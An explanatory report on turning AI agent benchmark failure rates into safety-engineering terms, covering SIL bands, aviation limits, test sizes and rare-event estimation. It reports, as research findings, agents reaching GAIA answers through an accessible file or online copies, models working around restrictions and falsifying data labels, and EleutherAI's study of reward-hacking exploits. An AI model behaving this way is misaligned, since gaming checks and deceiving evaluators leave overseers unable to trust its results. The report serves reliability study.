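Researchers report failures per note, per episode or per task. To compare these rates with 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or with a SIL band, an engineer also needs to know how often the situation arises and how often a failure in it leads to harm. The rate of harmful failures per hour is the product n × p × d × u, where:

- n is the number of opportunities to fail in an hour
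- p is the chance of failure at each opportunity
- d is the chance that a failure is dangerous
- u is the chance that nothing stops a dangerous failure before it does harm

Benchmarks estimate p and occasionally give a rough idea of d, while n depends on the job and u depends on the rest of the system. For a safety function that acts only when something goes wrong, p × d is the probability of failure on demand, and n is the number of demands per hour.

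In the invented water plant, multiplying 0.2 tasks per hour by a 0.5% chance of raising the alarm threshold gives 0.001 changes per hour. But each change silenced four alarms, so the plant had 0.004 silent alarms per hour. The formula counts each failure only once. If a failure stays in place and prevents the response to several later demands, the engineer also has to multiply by the number of those demands.

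### Two worked cases

In the table below, a process agent adjusts a plant once a minute, while an emergency assistant operates an aircraft's systems only when something has gone wrong.

| | Process agent | Emergency assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities per hour | 60 (assumed) | 10⁻⁵ (assumed) |
| Chance of failure at each | 10⁻⁴, counting only dangerous errors (assumed) | 2.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated cockpit) |
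| Chance that a failure is dangerous | Already included | 1 (assumed) |
| Chance that nothing stops it | 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| Harmful failures per hour | 6 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Multiple of the 10⁻⁹ limit | 6 million | 270 |

The process agent would cause harm about once every 167 hours, or once a week if it ran continuously. That rate is 600 times the upper limit for SIL 1, the least demanding level. The assumed error rate of 10⁻⁴ is not especially pessimistic, as it happens to equal the upper bound Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.1 working around restrictions. However, Anthropic's figure covers different conduct, much of which would do no harm in a plant. To meet 10⁻⁹ per hour without any safeguards, the agent could make a dangerous error in at most one of every 60 billion decisions.

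The assistant's 2.7% failure rate comes from AeroCopilotBench, in which Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke a safety constraint in 6 of 219 simulated emergencies. The assistant fails 270 times as often per opportunity as the process agent, but its hourly failure rate is about 22,000 times lower because it is needed far less often.

The assistant's figure is very rough. If the episodes were independent, six violations in 219 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 6%, but some were repeated attempts at the same tasks, so the range should be wider. Adding the episodes in which the model missed a critical goal could double the rate. But few breaches of a handbook rule would bring down an aircraft, and if only one in 100 did, the estimated rate would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The test also used light aircraft, while the 10⁻⁹ limit applies to large passenger aircraft.

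The definition of failure matters just as much when failures are measured per demand. A failure probability of 2.7% is within the SIL 1 band, but counting every incomplete procedure as a failure raises it to 27.4%, which is too high for any SIL.

The estimate also leaves out what the assistant does during the other 99,999 hours. If the assistant mistook a normal flight for an emergency and did something dangerous once in a million hours, that would add 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, nearly four times the rate from real emergencies. AeroCopilotBench can't measure this kind of failure, because Yuan and colleagues kept only tasks on which a program that does nothing scores zero.

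### When the model and its safeguards fail together

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose conditions at a plant are abnormal 1% of the time. In normal conditions, the model makes a dangerous error in one decision in 100,000, and a safeguard misses one in 1,000 of these errors. In abnormal conditions, the model makes a dangerous error in one decision in 100, and the safeguard misses half of them.

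The model's average error rate is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and the safeguard's average miss rate is 0.6%. Their product is 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ harmful failures per decision. The true rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, 76 times higher, because almost all the harm happens when the error rate and the miss rate are both highest. The example is invented, but models did cheat more on harder tasks, and a safeguard may well miss more failures in the same conditions. An engineer would avoid this mistake by calculating the failure rate separately for each kind of condition and adding the results, weighted by how often each condition occurs.

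Converting a task score into a failure rate requires an operational profile, and Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone has one for agents in general. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. They argue that none of this is well defined for an agent. An agent can reach the right result unsafely, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list, and its working conditions change along with the software, data and users around it.

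This is a good reason to distrust any single hourly rate for a general-purpose assistant, but the argument is weaker for an agent with a narrow job. At the water plant, engineers could define a dangerous failure as a level above 3 metres without an alarm, and use an independent gauge to measure how often the water gets that high.

### Long runs of decisions

The chance of at least one error grows with the number of decisions, following the same formula as for coding sessions, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. During an eight-hour shift, the process agent makes 480 decisions and has a 4.7% chance of at least one dangerous error. Over 30 days it makes 43,200 decisions, and the chance rises to 98.7%. To have a 99% chance of completing the 30 days without a dangerous error, the agent would need an error rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per decision, more than 400 times lower than assumed.

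Long procedures are also difficult because errors compound. GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of 51 tool calls per simulated emergency and succeeded in 72.6% of episodes. If any call could ruin an episode and all had the same independent chance of doing so, the model would need to get 99.4% of calls right to reach that success rate. The actual calls are less uniform, since many only read an instrument, but the calculation shows how a model can get nearly every step right and still fail more than a quarter of the time.

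### Repeated attempts at the same task

The formula can give wrong results when failures are not independent. One way to check for this is pass^k (success on all k attempts). In the earlier Incident-Arena example, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass^3 would be 38% (0.726³) if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, and 72.6% if the model always solved the same tasks. The observed figure was 53.4%, so its failures were partly random but tended to cluster on particular tasks.

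The table's last column gives the share of failed items (unmet goals or broken constraints) that the model failed again in at least one of its other two attempts at the same task.

| Model | Success per attempt | Predicted pass^3 if chance alone decided | Observed pass^3 | Failed items that failed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 38.3% | 53.4% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 21.0% | 42.5% | 56.4% |
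| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 20.4% | 50.7% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 46.1% | 9.8% | 28.8% | 57.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 2.3% | 12.3% | 71.6% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max succeeded about equally often, but Qwen's failures were much more repeatable. An engineer could find most of the tasks Qwen tends to fail by running each task a few times. Finding Gemini's would take longer, because it might succeed at a task three times and fail on the fourth. Across all 12 models, 30.6% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures.

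An average failure rate can therefore be a bad estimate for a particular emergency. When an engine caught fire in flight, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all six attempts in the Cessna but in only one of 12 in the Piper. By the benchmark's strict standard, its failure rate for an engine fire in the Piper is about 92%, compared with an average of 27.4% across all tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that clustered failures are easier to manage than unpredictable ones at the same success rate, since users can learn to avoid the tasks on which an agent always fails. That only works if someone has tested those tasks and users are able to avoid them. A crew can't avoid an engine fire, though it could respond to one without using the assistant.

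### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, presented their study at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They propose twelve metrics in four dimensions, and tried to make them independent of how often an agent succeeds:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well it performs when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
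- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how serious the breaches are.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web pages and files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also gave it five rewordings of each task and, in separate runs, made tools fail with 20% probability.

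The metric for consistent outcomes is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds on four of five attempts at a task scores 0.36 on that task, and one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. An agent that succeeds on all five scores 1, as does one that fails all five. A high score therefore means only that the agent's attempts tend to have the same outcome, which could be failure.

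Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* calculates an overall reliability score as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of progress brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Whether the gains are small depends partly on the scale used. The highest-scoring agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect score of 1, less than half the lowest-scoring agent's shortfall of 0.31. Most models also already scored near the maximum for coping with tool failures and new formats, which left little room for improvement. The evidence that gains are small is strongest for consistency, where the least accurate agent scored 0.72 and the most accurate 0.77. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as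 larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

These scores are not failure rates, so an engineer cannot put them into the formula. A reliability of 0.87, for example, does not mean that an agent fails 13% of the time. The safety metrics are closer to the formula's inputs. Rabanser and colleagues publish the share of tasks without a violation and the average severity of violations, which roughly correspond to p and d. The agent with the best record committed violations in about 1% of tasks. At ten customers an hour, it would break a rule about once every ten hours.

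Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score to avoid hiding rare catastrophes, but the combined safety score can hide them too. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and the worst counts as 1. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor violations in 4%. A safety engineer would want the violation rate and average severity reported separately, along with the number of severe cases.

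In the predictability results, newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures. An operator who reviewed only the tasks on which such a model was unsure would catch few more errors than one who reviewed the same number of tasks at random.

The study covers only two benchmarks, neither safety-critical, and uses a single software set-up for each. GPT-4o judged the violations, so its mistakes affect the safety scores. The customer service results come from only 26 of the original 50 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of metrics is subjective and that they used a setting that reduces randomness where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal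 use.

Reward hacking affected this study too. The Princeton researchers report that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in a directory they could access, and that many went straight to online copies of the answers. The researchers closed these routes before producing the final results. Otherwise, an agent that copied the answer every time would have looked both accurate and perfectly consistent.

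### What time horizons imply

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* relates an agent's success rate to the length of a task, measured by how long METR estimates it takes a human expert. Most of the tasks are in software. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success at each length, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

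A time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent runs, so it is not an average time between failures. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. An engineer would need the agent's own working time to convert a horizon into failures per hour, and METR doesn't report it.

Horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so two points determine it and anyone can extend it to higher success rates:

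| Required success rate | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (extrapolated) |
| 99.9% | About 2 seconds (extrapolated) |
| 99.99% | About 0.1 seconds (extrapolated) |

The extrapolated lengths are not credible measurements, since hardly any useful task takes a person a tenth of a second. But they show that a horizon of a couple of hours is almost no evidence of whether a model could meet a limit of one failure in 10,000. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all very short, and would be much more sensitive to faulty ones. If one task in 100 were impossible because of a design mistake, even a perfect agent could not score above 99% without cheating.

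Task length also explains only part of why agents fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average would be 50%, and it would succeed ten times out of ten on about 33% of tasks. If it had a 50% chance on every task, that figure would be about 0.1%. Very short tasks could also include some that a model always fails. If these were one in 1,000, its success rate could not exceed 99.9%, however short the tasks were.

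METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to those it measures. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondary account, puts Claude Mythos's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, about seven times GPT-5's figure nine months earlier.

If GPT-5's curve kept its shape and moved toward longer tasks, each doubling would cut the odds of failure on a given task by a factor of about 1.8. Reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.01% would take about eight doublings, or roughly two years at that pace. Reducing it from 1% to one in a billion would take about 28 doublings, or more than seven years. These forecasts deserve little weight because they rely on two data points for the pace and on a part of the curve that nobody has tested. But they suggest that models could quickly become able to do longer tasks while their failure rates fall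 only slowly toward 10⁻⁹.

The measurements are also becoming harder to make. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and reviewers have to check runs for reward hacking before it publishes a horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

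### Human error and the same limits

People do not meet 10⁻⁹ either. Engineers have published estimates of how often people make mistakes, and the best-known source is THERP, a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. The commission later published a simpler method called SPAR-H, and HEART is a British method from the 1980s. HSE's figures for alarms, given earlier, are on the same scale.

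| Situation | Chance of error | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Doing an unfamiliar task at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | HEART |
| Responding to an alarm | 0.1, or 0.01 at best | HSE |
| Omitting a step when not using the written procedure | 0.05 | THERP |
| Diagnosing a problem under ordinary conditions | 0.01 | SPAR-H |
| Omitting a step from a long checklist with boxes to tick | 0.003 | THERP |
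| Carrying out an action under ordinary conditions | 0.001 | SPAR-H |
| Doing a routine, highly practised task under very good conditions | 0.0004 | HEART |

These figures are rough and rely heavily on expert judgement. THERP gives its value of 0.05 an uncertainty factor of 5, so the range is 0.01 to 0.25. Assessors also adjust these values for stress, time pressure and training.

The two THERP values allow a rough comparison with the simulated cockpit. In one version of the Cessna's electrical fire, the crew must get 17 settings right before the fire goes out. A person without a checklist who omitted each setting with an independent probability of 0.05 would complete them all 42% of the time. With a checklist, the probability of omitting each setting would fall to 0.003, and the person would complete them all 95% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, working from memory, succeeded in 47% of its electrical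 fire episodes, some of which also required steps after the fire was out, so it may be no worse than a person without a checklist. But THERP's values describe nuclear plant staff, and a real crew would have the checklist.

Some people object that it is unfair to hold language models to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ when no human comes close to it. A person who made 60 routine decisions an hour, at HEART's error rate of 0.0004 per decision, would make about one error every 42 hours. If a quarter of those errors were dangerous, the person would make dangerous errors at the same rate as the process agent.

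A failure rate above 10⁻⁹ does not by itself rule out a model for a job that a person does now. The FAA's limit applies to an effect on the aircraft and has never applied to each decision a pilot makes. For a model in a pilot's role, the fairer comparison is with a pilot who has the same tasks, aids and safeguards. If the model replaced a relay or a valve controller, comparing it with a human operator would be unfair, because the requirement for that part was already much stricter.

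A model that takes over a human role and makes errors at a similar rate need not cause similar harm. Assuming that crews in the 1960s made one significant error every ten hours, the British estimate of one severe accident per million flight hours means that at most one error in 100,000 ended in such an accident. Pilots notice many of their own mistakes, their colleagues catch others, and designers have spent decades making aircraft tolerant of the errors people typically make. A model would benefit equally only if its errors were as easy to notice and undo. The evidence on this is not encouraging, since models in the simulated cockpit read an active fire warning and ended the episode anyway.

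A model may also make decisions far more often than the person it replaces. If the model makes one every second and the person made one every minute, the model's error rate per decision must be 60 times lower to cause the same number of errors per hour.

The human figures leave out most deliberate rule-breaking, so they also understate how often people fail. Workers silence nuisance alarms and skip checks, and a fair comparison would count these violations as well as a model's reward hacking. Limited evidence from METR's tasks suggests that people cheat less often than models in the same situation, but those people were doing paid software tasks, not operating a plant.

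A more serious difference is how errors spread. Pilots with the same training can share some misconceptions, but not every pilot has all of them. If an airline installed one of the models that wrongly closed the Piper's cowl flap, the same error would be present in every cockpit.

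## How much testing would show a low failure rate

Before putting one model in every cockpit, an airline would want evidence that the model rarely makes dangerous errors. The most direct evidence would be a long test in which the model never failed. A longer test can support a lower failure rate, but showing that the model meets aviation's strictest limit would take a discouragingly long one.

### The rule of three

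Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, an engineer can ask how high p could be before the clean result would have been surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small

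The rule of three states that if a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

In AeroCopilotBench, each model faced 219 simulated emergencies. A model that never broke a safety constraint in any of them could still have a true rate of 3/219, or 1.4%. That is good enough for SIL 1 but not for SIL 2, which would take about 300 clean emergencies. The same arithmetic gives the size of a clean test for other limits:

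| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1, 1 in 10 demands | 30 demands |
| SIL 2, 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands |
| SIL 3, 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| SIL 4, 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |
| Catastrophic condition in aviation, 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

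The bound means that if the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of the same size would finish without a failure. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower, and it does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

A model must also fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. In the SIL 3 test of 3,000 demands, a model that fails on average once in 1,000 demands would pass 5% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model could fail no more than about once in 58,000 demands.

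### When some trials fail

A test with one failure still bounds the failure rate, but the bound rises from 3/n to 4.7/n. It rises to 6.3/n with two failures and 7.8/n with three. A developer who saw one failure would need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000, including the one that failed, to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000.

When a test produces several failures, engineers usually report a lower limit on the failure rate as well as an upper one. GPT-5.6 Sol broke a constraint in 6 of 219 emergencies, which gives the range of 1% to 6% reported earlier. If the true rate were 6%, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of seeing six or fewer violations, and if it were 1%, there would be about the same chance of seeing six or more.

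Larger samples give narrower intervals. Apollo Research saw GPT-6 Astra falsify data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, which gives an interval of 0.10% to 0.27%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, which gives an interval of about 27% to 46%. Sol's rate is known much less precisely, but 100 runs were enough to show that it was higher than Astra's.

### Zero errors in Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing an AI that prescribes acne treatments. The state supervises the AI less closely after it has handled set numbers of patients. Its maker, Nolla Health, says this is the first US pilot in which a state regulator lets AI issue initial prescriptions. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the app produces a treatment plan. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of supervision. The last column assumes one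 prescription per patient.

| Stage | Who checks the prescriptions | Upper bound if reviewers find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each one before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | 3 divided by the number reviewed |

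Even with no errors in 500 patients' prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 170. To lower that upper limit to 0.1% in the third stage, physicians would have to review 3,000 prescriptions without finding an error. If they reviewed 10% of prescriptions, the app would issue about 30,000 in that time.

To advance in the pilot, Nolla must agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the agreement target, but the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%. With 25 disagreements in 500 cases, the range would narrow to about 3% to 7%. Some disagreements will not be errors by the AI, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams.

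Meeting the target of no serious adverse events in the first stage is weak evidence of the AI's own reliability, because two physicians can stop a bad prescription before it does harm. The physicians' corrections are more informative because they show what the AI would have done without them.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system must also miss no "hard stops", which are rules that make it block or escalate a case, for example when a patient is pregnant, under 18 or has severe acne. Only patients who meet one of these conditions test the rules. If 10 of the first 100 patients did, catching all ten would leave an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate. The rule of three gives 30% because it is less accurate for so few trials. The state can get better evidence from artificial cases, and its policy office says outside auditors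 will stress-test the guardrails.

The office also says that leaving the first stage requires a good record across "hundreds of cases", but the plan Nolla announced has 100 patients in that stage. Having 300 cases without a failure, rather than 100, would lower the bound from 3% to 1%.

The pilot is not reckless, because the AI can prescribe only creams and other topical drugs with a low risk of serious harm, and a severe adverse event returns the whole system to full physician review. Utah is mostly limiting the harm an error could do. The patient counts alone would not justify the same stages for a drug that could kill someone.

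Another Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has changed its rules in a way that addresses a common mistake in counting trials. The AI was originally due to move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications must reach 250 by itself. If ten groups had shared the original 250 equally, finding no errors would have bounded the average error rate at 1.2%, but the rate for any one group only at 11%. Under the new rule, finding no errors would bound each group's rate at 1.2%.

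### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers published in 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets the strictest safety limits. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing ten copies together would reduce the average wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. A single failure would also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

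When a program fails in testing, developers normally fix the bug and continue testing. Engineers have models that use the history of failures to predict the reliability of the latest version. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, that program would reach the required level after 23 fixes. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that waiting for the last one alone to appear would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

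Redundancy does not remove the problem either, because an engineer would have to show that the redundant versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it, and an engineer who assumed independence would claim a failure rate 1,000 times too low.

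Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely have to act and that engineers can test much faster than real time. They assume each test takes a tenth of a second, so a system that handles ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, compared with 1.3 years for one input a day and 16 days for one input a month. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to decide whether each answer was right.

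The exception matters for the emergency assistant in the earlier example, which an aircraft needs only once in 100,000 hours. To stay within 10⁻⁹ per hour, it may fail in at most one emergency in 10,000, and 30,000 clean emergencies would be enough to show that. If each simulated emergency took ten minutes, 100 copies of the model could finish in about two days. (This would not cover what the assistant does when there is no emergency.)

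The process agent, which adjusts a plant every minute, would need to make 180 billion decisions without a failure. Testing on this scale is less impractical than it was in 1993, when Butler and Finelli were thinking of expensive flight hardware, of which a manufacturer could rarely test more than ten copies. A developer with enough computing power could run a million copies of a language model and collect the required three billion hours in about four months. At a tenth of a cent per decision, the test would cost $180 million.

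For a language model, the simulator and the grading may be bigger obstacles than the length of the test. Testers would need a simulator that matches a real plant down to events that happen once in a billion hours, and they would have to grade 180 billion decisions correctly. If the simulator left out a fault that confuses the model, running the test for longer would not reveal the resulting failures.

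### What earlier evidence can add

The other paper approaches the question through Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate (a prior) and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the chance that a system will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure:

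R = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

The numbers *a* and *b* describe the prior. Roughly, the assessor starts as confident as someone who had already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. For an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge, the formula reduces to *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If the independent recorder at the invented water plant showed no silent alarms in 1,000 hours, an assessor with no prior knowledge would give the plant a 99% chance of having none in the next ten hours, a 50% chance for the next 1,000 hours, and only about a 10% chance for the next year. This assessor always gives even odds that a period without silent alarms will be followed by another of the same length, and so would need to have seen a billion such hours before giving even odds for the next billion.

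A strong prior gives a better number, but almost all of that number comes from the prior. If an assessor sets *a* = 1 and already gives even odds that the system will last a million hours, 1,000 hours of testing without a failure raise the even-odds lifetime to only 1,001,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that someone who wants to claim a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must believe it before the test.

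Littlewood and Strigini then ask what could justify such a belief. One possibility is the developer's record. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes it is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the projects were alike and that somebody confirmed the earlier products met the target. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Combining a good record with a failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but they do not expect a dramatic improvement.

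Developers of language models also cannot assume that one model's record will carry over to the next. When OpenAI forecast misbehaviour rates for a new model, one actual rate was 21 times higher than predicted.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use prior beliefs without specifying a full prior distribution. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this system fails at most once in 10,000 demands". Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

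Suppose the assessor wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the 90% of belief sits exactly at 1 in 10,000, and the other 10% sits just above 1 in 1,000, where a clean test has the most trouble ruling it out. If θ is the starting confidence, ε the rate in the assessor's statement and L the limit to be claimed, the confidence after n clean trials is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

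With these numbers, 1,000 clean trials raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95.7%, and 3,000 raise it to 99.3%. Critics can also argue about one explicit statement instead of a full prior distribution. But if the assessor had stated only that the system meets the limit (ε = L), confidence would stay at 90% however long the test lasted. The remaining doubt would then be about rates barely above the limit, which produce clean tests almost as often as a rate at the limit.

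Testing adds very little confidence that a system meets the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, even when the assessor starts with a favorable prior. Suppose the assessor is already 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times better than required. A million hours (114 years) of testing without a failure would raise confidence that the system meets the limit from 90% to 90.01%.

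Very reliable software does exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the telephone switches in the US Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by running large numbers of them for years. Such evidence would come too late for a system whose first failure could be a catastrophe.

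### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The rule of three treats all trials without a failure alike, although the model may have come close to failing in some but not in others. Language models provide more information than most software because they also assign probabilities to outputs they did not produce. Several research groups have tried to use these probabilities to estimate the rates of failures that never occurred in a test.

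In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the probability that a particular query will produce a bad answer. They can measure this by asking the same question many times or, with less computation, by reading the model's probability for a specific harmful text. A few queries usually account for most of the risk, so they look at how the highest risk from any single query rises as the number of queries grows. They fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test, on a scale where the pattern should be roughly straight, and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

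The line means that if the worst query produces a bad answer once in 10ˣ attempts, x shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a bad answer once in 10⁸ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking at this rate, it will be 4.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would produce a bad answer about once in 2,400 attempts, even though a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no bad answers.

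Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly used the probability of a specific text as a stand-in for a useful answer. The models were Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the versions of each from before the final training. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed very badly. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

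These results are useful to a developer who wants to know what failures a hundred times as many users might find. They are less useful for a safety case, where an engineer may need an estimate that is right to within a factor of two or three and cannot accept one that is too low a third of the time. The method also assumes that real queries come from the same mix as the test queries. Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts over at most three powers of ten, but going from 1,000 trials to a failure rate of one in a billion would require a forecast over six.

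In importance sampling, the tester makes a rare event common, counts how often it happens, and then corrects for having made it more common. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, applied this to reward hacking in coding problems. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning, choosing words that tended to lead towards an exploit, and let the model continue. For example, if the model would begin that way by itself once in a million attempts, and 4% of the continuations end in an exploit, that opening adds 0.04 × 10⁻⁶, or 4 × 10⁻⁸, to the estimated rate.

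EleutherAI trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20b, on examples of exploits and saved copies of it as its cheating rate rose. Then they compared the estimates with the rates they measured by simply running the model, up to 64 times per problem:

| Saved copy | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Estimate divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | 0.00001 |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 0.00001 |
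| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 0.003 |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 0.18 |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 3.9 |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.7 |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of up to 100,000. The first measured rate is uncertain because it rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but even the lower end of the interval for two in 10,000, 0.0024%, is about 8,000 times the estimate. EleutherAI describes the later estimates as converging with the measured rates. They are closer, but two of them exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability.

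The early failure occurred because the researchers had assumed that a model would think about cheating before it cheated. In 35 of the 56 exploits by copy 15 that they examined, the reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had reasoned innocently and happened to write code that exploited the checker, so openings about cheating missed the most common type of exploit. An estimate of this kind covers only the routes to failure that the tester thought to look for.

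The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend across the first few copies correctly separated all 6 cases in which a type of exploit later became common from the 10 in which it did not. EleutherAI warns that this was an easy task, since it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other material. A developer could use such a trend as an early warning during training, but not as an estimate of the failure rate.

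Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a more controlled version of the problem. They specified the distribution of inputs and estimated how often a small model would rank a particular word fragment as the most probable next one. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, with methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate beyond the observed range. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat ordinary random sampling.

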